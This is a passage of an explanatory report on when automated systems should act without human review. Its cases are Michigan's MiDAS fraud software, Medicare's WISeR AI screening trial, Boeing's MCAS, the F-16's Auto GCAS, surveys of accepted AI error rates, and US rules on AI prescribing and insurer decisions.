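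An earlier review of some of the automated cases had found 93 percent of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding based only on an unanswered questionnaire, whatever the claimant had done. These percentages therefore do not mean that 85 percent of the people had been paid correctly, and MiDAS may have been fairly good at detecting overpayments. If the agency had used it only to flag them, the same errors would have led to a phone call or a bill instead of a fourfold penalty.

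The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators helped, but it probably overstates how much. The agency may have referred cases with stronger evidence to them. Staff who decided cases also used the same decision rules and data as the software, so an investigator who trusted averaged wages would have confirmed the software's mistake. About halfway through the review of cases with staff involvement, averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

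It is unclear how many decisions were automatic. The review classed 64 percent of its cases as resolved by computer, while the agency had estimated that about 15 percent of fraud findings came from "auto-adjudication". The term had no settled meaning, because staff could do almost any step of a case and leave the rest to the software.

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, and after the review it began refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants sued in 2015, but the state did not agree to pay the $20 million settlement until 2022. Michigan's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). About 3,000 people shared the settlement, which a court approved in January 2024 (Carr,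 *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), whereas the agency's review had covered almost 50,000.

### Medicare's trial of AI screening

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there who want to know in advance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, now need approval. The government chose services it considers prone to fraud or overuse. KFF Health News reported in June 2026 that Medicare's spending on one of them, skin substitutes for wounds, had risen by nearly 700 percent in two years.

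A different technology company handles the requests in each state. The doctor uploads the patient's records, and the company's software compares them with Medicare's rules. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the company for Oklahoma, told BBC Science Focus (*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*) that its AI approves a request at once if it meets the rules and otherwise passes it to a nurse or doctor. The AI "can only be used to say yes", he said. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the trial, says that in all six states a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and that doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company.

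As designed, WISeR resembles the chest X-ray software described earlier, which acts alone on the cases it clears and leaves the rest to people. A wrong approval costs Medicare money but does not delay anyone's treatment.

BBC Science Focus reports that Humata's AI has an "88-per-cent accuracy rate". KFF Health News defines what is probably the same figure more narrowly, as the share of requests supported by the clinical data that the AI immediately approves. Of 1,000 patients who qualify, 880 would be approved immediately and 120 would depend on a human reviewer. The figure does not measure how many of those 120 the reviewer wrongly refuses, or how many patients the AI approves who don't qualify.

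Patients and doctors describe a process quite different from the official design. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with severe back pain, was refused an injection three times and believed that an AI had made the decision. A medical practice in Washington state told BBC Science Focus that it had won every appeal it submitted, and that the reasons for refusal often did not match the doctor's findings. KFF Health News reported that James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer still refused the procedure because of numbness. Some doctors suspect that the AI invents such details. Friese had not heard of any such cases, and a human reviewer in a hurry can also misread a record.

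Both accounts could be true. A clinician who receives a case marked "refuse", with a drafted reason, may approve the refusal without reading the file closely, which would be automation bias. The clinician has less of a recommendation to follow if told only that the software could not find enough information. Friese describes this second arrangement at Humata, but BBC Science Focus describes WISeR more generally as having a clinician review the AI's denials. To show who is really deciding, CMS would need to publish how often clinicians overrule the software and how long they spend on each case.

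Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a report that about 62 percent of requests in Texas received initial approval, which rose to 84 percent after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that had not passed at first. The figures don't show whether the software was unsure about those requests or had refused them, leaving doctors to contest the refusals. In the first case the safeguard worked, but in the second the initial decision was wrong more often than right.

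The final refusal rate of 16 percent is not far above the 12 percent that KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives for private Medicare plans. But those plans review many other services, so the comparison does not show whether WISeR refuses too many requests. Washington looks worse than Texas. Virtix Health, the company there, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to CMS records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

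The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to payment. They lose the fee if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS says it also adjusts their pay for quality. EFF found that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Appeals are a weak deterrent if few people make them, and KFF found that they are rare in private Medicare plans, although 67 percent succeed. A company can therefore profit from a wrong refusal by software or a clinician as long as nobody contests it.

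Delays are the best-documented harm. CMS expects an answer within three days, but the University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Cantwell opposes WISeR, but CMS's letters to the companies support her complaint. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start.

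Hanson points out that the letters do not prove that anyone lost necessary care. CMS has evidence from an earlier programme, in which advance approval for routine ambulance journeys did not lead to more hospital admissions or deaths, according to the Federal Register (2025). This evidence is relevant but limited, because neither count would include pain from a delayed injection.

The record establishes that many answers were late and that the companies have a financial reason to refuse, but not how many refusals were wrong or how much the AI influenced them. In June, Representative Suzan DelBene (2026) and other members of Congress asked CMS for each state's approvals, refusals and appeals. The Senate declined in July to take up a repeal, and WISeR was still running in November.

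### Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner has a program called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Two sensors measure that angle, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, false readings from one sensor on each plane activated MCAS, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Repetition made the action more dangerous than a single wrong push. AirInsight, an aviation news site, explains that MCAS commanded the nose down every five seconds and that pilots did not know the program existed. A pilot could pull the nose back up, but the sensor reading was still wrong, so MCAS pushed it down again.

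Boeing at first defended using a single sensor, according to AVweb's *Boeing Confirms 737 MAX Software Changes, Defends Design*. The design that returned to service in 2020 changed both the sensor input and how MCAS responds to it. Boeing's *737 Updates* says the computers now compare the two sensors before MCAS activates. Aviation Today (2020) quotes the Federal Aviation Administration's order, which permits only one activation each time the sensors detect a steep angle. The order also limits the size of the nose-down push, so a pilot can always counter it with the control column alone.

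To see why the second sensor matters, suppose each sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000, an invented figure. A program that relies on one sensor would be 99.999 percent reliable by that measure, but over a million flights it would act on a false reading about ten times. If faults in the two sensors are unrelated, both would be wrong on only one flight in 10 billion. Anything that affects both at once, such as ice, would raise that rate.

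Adding a second sensor also creates a problem, because the two would disagree on about one flight in 50,000 and the computer could not determine which was right. When they disagree, the redesigned system switches MCAS off, which is safe only because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

The limits on what the new MCAS can do protect passengers even if its comparison of the two sensors fails. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, MCAS would still push the nose down, but only once and by an amount the pilot could overcome. If Boeing had only made the sensor more accurate, crashes would have become rarer, but a false reading would have been just as deadly.

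### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

Three-quarters of deaths in F-16 fighter jets happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Some of these pilots are concentrating on a target, and others have passed out because a hard turn drained blood from the brain.

Older F-16s had a system that could only warn the pilot to pull up. A former F-16 pilot writing for SOFREP, a military news site, recalls that the warnings usually came late and included false alarms. Even a better warning would not have helped an unconscious pilot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that any further large fall in crashes would require a system that could take control, fly the aircraft out of danger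 and then return control to the pilot.

The automatic system, known as Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and works out whether it can still avoid the ground. When almost no time is left, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system pulled the jet out of its dive. In a fast dive, that last moment can come while the jet is still high. The system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet in two later rescues, according to Popular Science.

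Acting earlier would leave a larger safety margin but cause many needless interventions. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and interrupting them could spoil an attack and would give them a reason to switch the system off. Engineers at Edwards Air Force Base therefore adjusted the system's predictions, recovery manoeuvres and height margins to reduce what they call nuisance activations while protecting pilots in more situations.

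Waiting also improves the evidence. A conscious pilot who means to pull up will normally have done so before the last moment, so in most of the remaining cases the pilot can't pull up or hasn't noticed the need to. The delayed settings on implanted defibrillators worked similarly. Each second of waiting raises the probability that the intervention is needed, the quantity compared with the action threshold, until waiting any longer would make the intervention useless.

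The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and a later count in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One aircraft carried two people, which presumably explains why each count has one more pilot than aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, but there is little doubt about a rescue when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes is harder to assess, because a count of rescues leaves out needless interventions and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

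### Why the outcomes differed

These cases show how a system's design changes the damage a wrong signal can do, but they cannot show how often automated decisions go wrong. Courts and reporters investigate failures rather than benefits that arrived on time or treatments that software approved in a second. Some errors also go unnoticed, such as a WISeR approval for a procedure the patient did not need. The F-16 rescues are well known partly because they are dramatic.

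| | Michigan | WISeR | Original MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the action? | Yes, but refunds took years | Yes, but not the weeks of pain | Only within seconds | Yes, the pilot takes back control |
| How soon must someone act? | No urgency | Days or weeks | Seconds | Seconds |
| What confirms the signal? | Often nothing | A clinician who works for the company | Nothing | The pilot's failure to pull up |
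| Can the affected person object in time? | Only if the notice reached them | Yes, but they may wait weeks | Pilots could resist but did not know about the system | Yes, by overriding it, if conscious |

Michigan had the weakest reason to let software act alone. MiDAS examined claims up to six years old, so another month of checking would have done very little harm, while a wrong decision could cost someone thousands of dollars. Under the earlier review rule, both facts favour review. The F-16 is the opposite case, since the pilot would die waiting for approval and a needless climb usually wastes a few seconds of flying.

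A need to act quickly justifies automation only if a wrong action would be mild or easy to stop. MCAS also had to act within seconds, but the original version met neither condition, and pilots had only seconds to undo its mistakes.

A right to object is also worth less if it takes too long to use. According to Cantwell's report, Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old in Washington state, got a WISeR refusal reversed, but approval came more than seven weeks after the first request. While waiting, Edgerly was in too much back pain to drive or leave the house. The reversal would count as a success for the appeals process, even though the delay had already harmed Edgerly.

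A second check helps most when it draws on different evidence. The second sensor on the 737 MAX takes its own measurement, whereas Michigan's investigators often started from the same averaged wages as the computer. A WISeR clinician can read the patient's original records, which is an advantage over the Michigan arrangement, but the clinician works for a company that may earn more from a refusal.

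Both MiDAS and Auto GCAS treat a person's failure to respond as a reason to act. A conscious pilot heading for the ground will almost always pull up, so the lack of a response is strong evidence that the pilot needs help. Honest claimants left MiDAS questionnaires unanswered for many reasons, such as having moved, missed an email or stopped claiming years before. If honest and dishonest claimants are equally likely not to reply, a missing reply is not evidence of fraud, even if the software records it accurately.

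## Error rates people accept and the case for human accountability

The review rule calculates the highest acceptable error rate from the harm mistakes cause and the burden of review and delay. Researchers have also asked doctors and patients what error rates they would accept. Their answers may reveal concerns that the rule leaves out, such as who is responsible for a mistake, but they cannot show which systems are safe.

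### A poll in a Danish radiology department

Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg University Hospital in Copenhagen introduced AI that diagnoses osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The AI sorted patients without immediate supervision, although a specialist read every image later. A local expert said that the AI misdiagnosed the first patient and that the team was surprised at how sceptical they became. Yet the AI had made errors in 13 percent of cases in an earlier test, so it had about a one-in-eight chance of misdiagnosing any given patient.

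The team then polled the department, as Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* At a morning conference in February 2022, radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators used a phone app to give the error rates they would accept from people and from AI when reporting on knee osteoarthritis. The average answer among 44 staff was 11.3 percent for people and 6.8 percent for AI.

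The answers varied widely. For AI, the standard deviation was 8.8 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can accept fewer than zero errors, many staff must have accepted very few and some far more. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted errors in 30 percent of cases from people and 80 percent from AI. That person may have misread the question, but including them would narrow the gap from 4.5 to 3.3 points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap would then no longer be statistically significant, so the result may be fragile.

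Everyone also answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answers about AI. The poll covered only one low-risk task. A wrong diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis may lead to an unnecessary scan or operation, but it is unlikely to kill anyone. So the same staff might accept far fewer errors from AI that looks for bleeding in the brain.

### What specialists and patients ask for

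*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) covered 632 specialists and trainees in ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology in Australia and New Zealand. It asked how well AI should perform compared with specialists, rather than asking for a percentage. For disease screening, 64 percent wanted AI to do better than the average specialist, and 80 percent wanted this of AI that helps specialists diagnose. About one in six wanted screening AI to outperform even the best specialist, and about one in four wanted this of AI that supports diagnosis.

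Respondents may demand more of software when a specialist makes the final decision because a specialist has little reason to consult a tool that is no more accurate than they are, while a screening tool can help people who would otherwise have no test. This explanation fits their ranking of better access to screening as AI's greatest potential benefit.

These answers date from mid-2019, and four in five respondents had never used AI in their clinical work. Only 5 percent of the radiologists' college and 20 percent of the ophthalmologists' college completed the survey, so it may overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

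Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) had patients make trade-offs in their study, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*. Macular disease damages the centre of the retina, and many people with one form of it need repeated eye injections, which doctors schedule using scans. The researchers asked readers of a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of deciding when to give the next injection, and 181 people finished. From the rankings, the researchers calculated how much participants liked each option and how much each feature influenced them.

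| Feature | Average score for each option | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%: 0.86; 10%: 0.07; 20%: −0.93 | 34.4% |
| Second check | By a human: 0.90; by AI: 0.74; none: −1.65 | 33.6% |
| Time to result | One day: 0.20; two days: 0.10; four days: −0.30 | 21.1% |
| First reader | Human: 0.01; AI: −0.01 | 10.9% |

On average, participants hardly cared whether a human or an AI read the scan first, but individuals may have cared more. The first reader still accounted for 10.9 percent of importance, probably in part because some people preferred a human and others preferred AI, so their scores cancelled out in the average.

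The scores also show how much participants valued a human check. A reader who is wrong 20 percent of the time, with a check, scores −0.03 in total, while a reader who is wrong 5 percent of the time, without one, scores −0.79. If participants took the error rate to mean errors before the check, the checker would have to catch three-quarters of the errors for the two options to be equally accurate. That is more than the 60 percent assumed in the earlier examples, and experiments on human review give little reason to expect it. If participants took it to mean errors after the check, they valued checking for some reason other than accuracy.

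The study cannot show whether patients would accept unchecked AI that was 99 percent accurate, because the lowest error rate it included was 5 percent. Participants were also volunteers, and more than half of those who started did not finish the ranking. Perhaps the most frequent comment was that AI should assist while a human makes the final decision, which the rankings alone would not have suggested.

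### Public opinion on AI without a clinician

The larger public surveys are consistent with those comments. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. Respondents were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks, but largely did not want it to work without human oversight. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims, the kind of decision at issue in Medicare's trial.

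CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that more than half of respondents would let AI analyse scans and laboratory tests if a health professional supervised it. A Gallup poll in November had similar results. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* that patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than clinicians assumed, but wanted human oversight.

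People may also care about the order in which the human and the AI work. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 American adults, 63 percent most trusted a physician who diagnosed a complex case without AI. 27 percent preferred a physician who diagnosed the case and then consulted AI, and only 8 percent preferred AI making the diagnosis and a physician checking it. Yet organisations often introduce AI in that last order, as Utah did in the first phase of its pilot, because it saves the most time while keeping a person involved.

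The respondents' preference makes some sense because a physician who has already reached a diagnosis is less likely to adopt the software's mistake unknowingly. But trust in a physician working alone is not evidence that the physician makes fewer errors. Opinions may also change with experience. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites experiments in which people accepted AI-based care more readily when physicians endorsed and explained the system.

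People don't have to give anything up when they answer a question about comfort. The macular patients had to weigh a human reader against fewer errors and a faster result, and on average they gave the human reader almost no weight. A survey would be more useful for deciding when AI should act alone if people had to choose between a doctor who harms 30 patients in 10,000 and software that harms 10.

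### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

If the Danish department set its limits at the average error rates its staff said they would accept, it could end up with more errors. Suppose AI misreads 9 percent of 10,000 knee X-rays and people misread 11 percent. The department would reject the AI and keep the people, and 200 more patients would get a wrong diagnosis. If the errors are equally serious, the stricter standard for AI harms patients. The human error rate in this example is realistic, because people in an earlier study disagreed with experts on 10 to 14 percent of such images. Staff would accept roughly that rate from a colleague but only about half of it from AI.

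One reason to set a stricter standard for AI is that a single software fault can cause many errors before anyone finds it. But a hospital can reduce that danger by introducing the software gradually and monitoring it, which may help more than requiring a slightly lower average error rate.

A better reason for extra caution is that new software may fail in ways nobody has seen, whereas radiologists have long experience of how their colleagues go wrong. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that fear of unknown errors contributes to mistrust. A hospital could reasonably require that even the highest plausible estimate of the software's error rate be below the human rate, but the case for extra caution weakens as evidence accumulates. If AI made nine errors on 100 test images, its true error rate could be as high as 16 percent, worse than the 11 percent for people. If it made 900 errors on 10,000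 representative images, its true rate would be unlikely to exceed 10 percent.

The third concern is that nobody may be clearly responsible when software makes a mistake. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum", meaning that organisations have not clearly divided up the work of testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Greater accuracy would reduce the number of patients affected by mistakes, but those still affected would find it no easier to learn what happened or get compensation unless organisations assigned that responsibility.

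People may also be less forgiving of machines for social reasons. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that staff know and like their coworkers, and that a new coworker learns from mistakes. Most approved medical AI does not change with use, so it gives the same answer to the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. A department that has no way to get an error corrected has good reason to be less patient with the software, but disliking the software does not justify giving patients a less accurate reader.

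A looser standard sometimes makes sense. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether slightly less accurate AI might be worth using where radiologists are scarce, and conclude that AI should not necessarily have to make fewer errors than people. The eye-screening system described earlier supports their conclusion, since many people with diabetes would otherwise not have been examined.

### Parsons and Rodman's argument

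Physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School make a case in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2026) for human decisions that does not depend on doctors being more accurate than AI. UVA Research News summarises it in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment, unlike making a diagnosis, has no single correct answer. Clinical trials often leave out patients who have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or unusual goals. A doctor may therefore be right to depart from a guideline, and "someone must answer for that deviation."

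They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". Accountability requires the clinician to think about the decision and have a stake in its outcome. In their view, a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

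The argument is most convincing when a decision depends on what the patient values. Someone deciding whether to take a blood thinner has to weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed, and better predictions cannot determine how much each matters to that person. The argument is weaker when nearly everyone would want the same thing, such as a shock for ventricular fibrillation or less insulin when their glucose is falling at 2 a.m. Even with the blood thinner, the values that matter are the patient's, and software could ask about them, although a doctor may be better at helping a patient who is unsure.

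Having a stake in the outcome plausibly changes people's decisions, but it may not improve them. The specialist in the earlier thyroid example might order an unnecessary biopsy to avoid blame. Researchers quoted by Medical Economics say doctors are in a "no-win" position when they bear full responsibility for tools they may not understand. One of them, Christopher Myers, compares this to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying. If accountability does improve clinicians' decisions, their patients should have better outcomes, and trials could test that. If software harms fewer patients than clinicians do, insisting on a clinician means accepting more injuries so that a particular person can be held accountable for them.

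Parsons and Rodman set a demanding standard for clinicians as well. A doctor who approves 300 drafted renewals at four seconds each is not reasoning about them, so by their definition the doctor does not own those decisions. Their argument therefore does not support having a doctor sign only to put a name on the software's output. Doctors who leave most decisions to software may also lose the skill to make the rest. The American College of Physicians treats this loss as an ethical issue in guidance described by epocrates, because patients suffer when software errs and the physician can no longer tell.

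The same guidance says autonomous AI should be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always able to bring in a clinician. These limits would suit vitamin renewals. But some high-risk decisions, such as whether a defibrillator should deliver a shock, cannot wait for a clinician, and a rule based only on risk would keep AI out of them.

Implanted defibrillators also show that a clinician can be accountable without approving each action. The device acts alone, but a cardiologist chooses its settings for a particular patient, explains them, and can change them after an unnecessary shock. The cardiologist may well see the patient again. Someone could take similar responsibility for software that renews prescriptions, but only if they know the patients or follow what happens to them. A physician who approves a list of 192 drugs for thousands of strangers has a much weaker claim to be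 responsible for each renewal.

### Whether a company can answer for the decision

One reply to Parsons and Rodman is that a company can accept liability and an insurer can pay the claims. The maker of the eye-screening system already accepts liability by contract. A company also loses money when errors are repeated, and it can correct a software fault everywhere at once, which no individual doctor can do.

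The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to move liability in this direction. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals or insurers to be responsible for harm from products they require doctors to use. Its proposals also target contract clauses that protect vendors (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

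The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in shifting liability to others. Its position is also in tension with Parsons and Rodman's, because doctors who keep the final decision but are shielded from its legal consequences have less of the personal stake that is supposed to improve their judgment. The two positions are compatible if doctors are responsible for their own reasoning and companies are responsible for faults that doctors could not have detected, but it may be hard to tell these apart after a patient has been harmed.

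Companies can also use a human reviewer to avoid liability. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Other companies try to limit their liability through their terms of service, as Doctronic did before Utah objected. When a clinician stays in charge, the patient can therefore have a claim against the doctor but none against the company that made the mistake and could prevent the next one.

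Lawsuits are an unreliable incentive. Michelle Mello, the health law scholar who warned about scope creep in Utah, argues in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. Mello also thinks hospitals and clinicians may be more likely to be held liable when a person is involved in the decision. A hospital that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might therefore choose a worse system or remove a useful reviewer.

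A company that pays every valid claim still provides only part of what Parsons and Rodman mean by accountability. Agyei distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, regulatory oversight, and institutional governance. An insurer can compensate a patient for a bleed, but somebody still has to explain what happened, treat the bleed, and decide whether to restart the drug. A hospital could assign those duties to a clinician even if software had made the original decision.

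Patients seem to want a doctor to have this responsibility. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71 percent of respondents said the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9 percent disagreed. Respondents were divided on whether AI would make more or fewer errors than doctors, so their preference does not seem to rest mainly on accuracy. This supports Parsons and Rodman's argument. The macular patients fit it less well, because they valued a second check by AI almost as much as one by a human, and an AI checker cannot be held accountable.

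Neither group was asked to choose between a doctor who approves every case and a doctor who sets the rules, monitors the results and sees patients when something goes wrong. Many patients might accept the second arrangement if it were safer or faster. Patients who would not accept it could ask for a doctor to decide, as long as this did not mean a much longer wait.

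## What laws and regulators require before a system may act

The main American and European laws on automated medical decisions set no minimum accuracy for software that acts alone. They use other criteria, such as whether a professional can check the software's reasoning or whether its decision goes against the patient. Regulators consider accuracy when they assess a particular product. The eye-screening system described earlier had to reach 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity.

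### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on this exemption, which has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart rhythm.
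- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, or supports them, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

Software that recommends a blood test for a patient on lisinopril could be exempt if it shows the doctor the date of the last test and the guideline it is applying, because the doctor can check both. Software that reads X-rays cannot be exempt, however well it explains its results, because it analyses images.

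The fourth condition depends on what the maker intends and what the doctor is able to check, so the software keeps its exemption even if the doctor never looks at the reasons. The condition is a weak safeguard if reviewers behave like the participants in the Ohio State experiment, who followed wrong predictions even with notes on the patient's data in front of them.

The FDA loosened its reading of the exemption in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had expected software to offer a clinician several options. Critics argued that some of the agency's conditions had no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the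 other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". A doctor who sees one recommendation has less reason to think about alternatives, so the change brings some unregulated software closer to drafting decisions that the doctor only has to approve.

### Whether software can prescribe

Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that Doctronic's software is a medical device under FDA guidance. The exemption from device regulation covers software that advises a professional, but in the later phases of the Utah pilot the software would renew a prescription before any professional saw the case. Doctronic has a better argument for the exemption in phase one, when a physician approves every renewal. But the software also questions patients directly, and the exemption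 does not cover software meant for patients.

Other critics read the law the same way. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article saying the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the pilot "might be a violation of the law" and that its future depends on the FDA. The FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot when Bressman wrote in April 2026.

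Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate through professional licences. A 2024 state law gave Utah's AI office the power to waive rules, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, but a state can waive only its own rules. The Next Web (2026) points out that Utah has no authority to decide whether the software is a medical device, and that its agreement does not require the FDA's approval before the pilot expands.

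State and federal rules usually apply to different things. A state licenses the surgeon, and the FDA regulates the surgical robot. Software that prescribes is hard to classify because it takes both roles. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's system as conducting an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process" of a licensed physician. That description supports Utah's claim that the software is practising medicine. It also supports the critics, since software intended to assess and treat patients fits the federal definition of a device. Both could be right, and the software would then need permission from the state and the FDA.

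Federal law also requires a prescription to come from a licensed practitioner, and Public Citizen says it is unclear whether software can count as one. Utah's agreement partly avoids the problem because a physician is the named prescriber. A bill in Congress would settle the question by letting AI count as a practitioner if a state authorises it and the FDA approves it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Bressman notes that the bill has not left committee, but takes it as a sign that the law is at least unsettled. The bill is only weak evidence of that, because legislators also propose bills to confirm what they think the law already allows.

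### The FDA's current position

On August 18, 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that it grades risk on two scales. One is what the software does:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act.
2. It directs someone towards an action.
3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
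4. It acts fully autonomously.

The other scale is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing as an example of fully autonomous action. Software that renewed vitamin prescriptions and software that renewed blood thinner prescriptions would therefore be at the same point on the autonomy scale but far apart on this one.

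Neither scale includes an error rate. Accuracy would matter later, as part of the evidence that a device is safe enough for its level of risk. This order makes sense because the acceptable error rate under the earlier review rule also depends on how bad an error would be. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level would need.

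The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. Its web page says that the paper is not draft guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments and plans to develop a policy. Covington warns that a formal policy could take months or years.

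It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Yet in June the company UpDoc had announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes software, which it called the first such device to use large language models with patients. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, patients report their data to the software by voice or chat and receive new instructions under a treatment plan their clinician has specified.

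The two statements may be compatible. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* says the public record describes software for managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes, not a general AI doctor. Perhaps the FDA regards the fixed treatment plan as the device and the chatbot as a way to communicate with it. As with an implanted defibrillator, a clinician sets UpDoc's rules for each patient and the software applies them.

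MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies offer products to patients without the prior authorisation otherwise required, while they collect data from real use. One participating company, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI.

### California's rule for insurers

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care because of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

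An insurer can still let software approve a request, as Medicare's WISeR trial does, but a professional has to make the decision when the software recommends a denial, even if 99 percent of those recommendations are right. The law mentions accuracy only in requiring insurers to periodically review and revise their tools to make them as accurate and reliable as possible.

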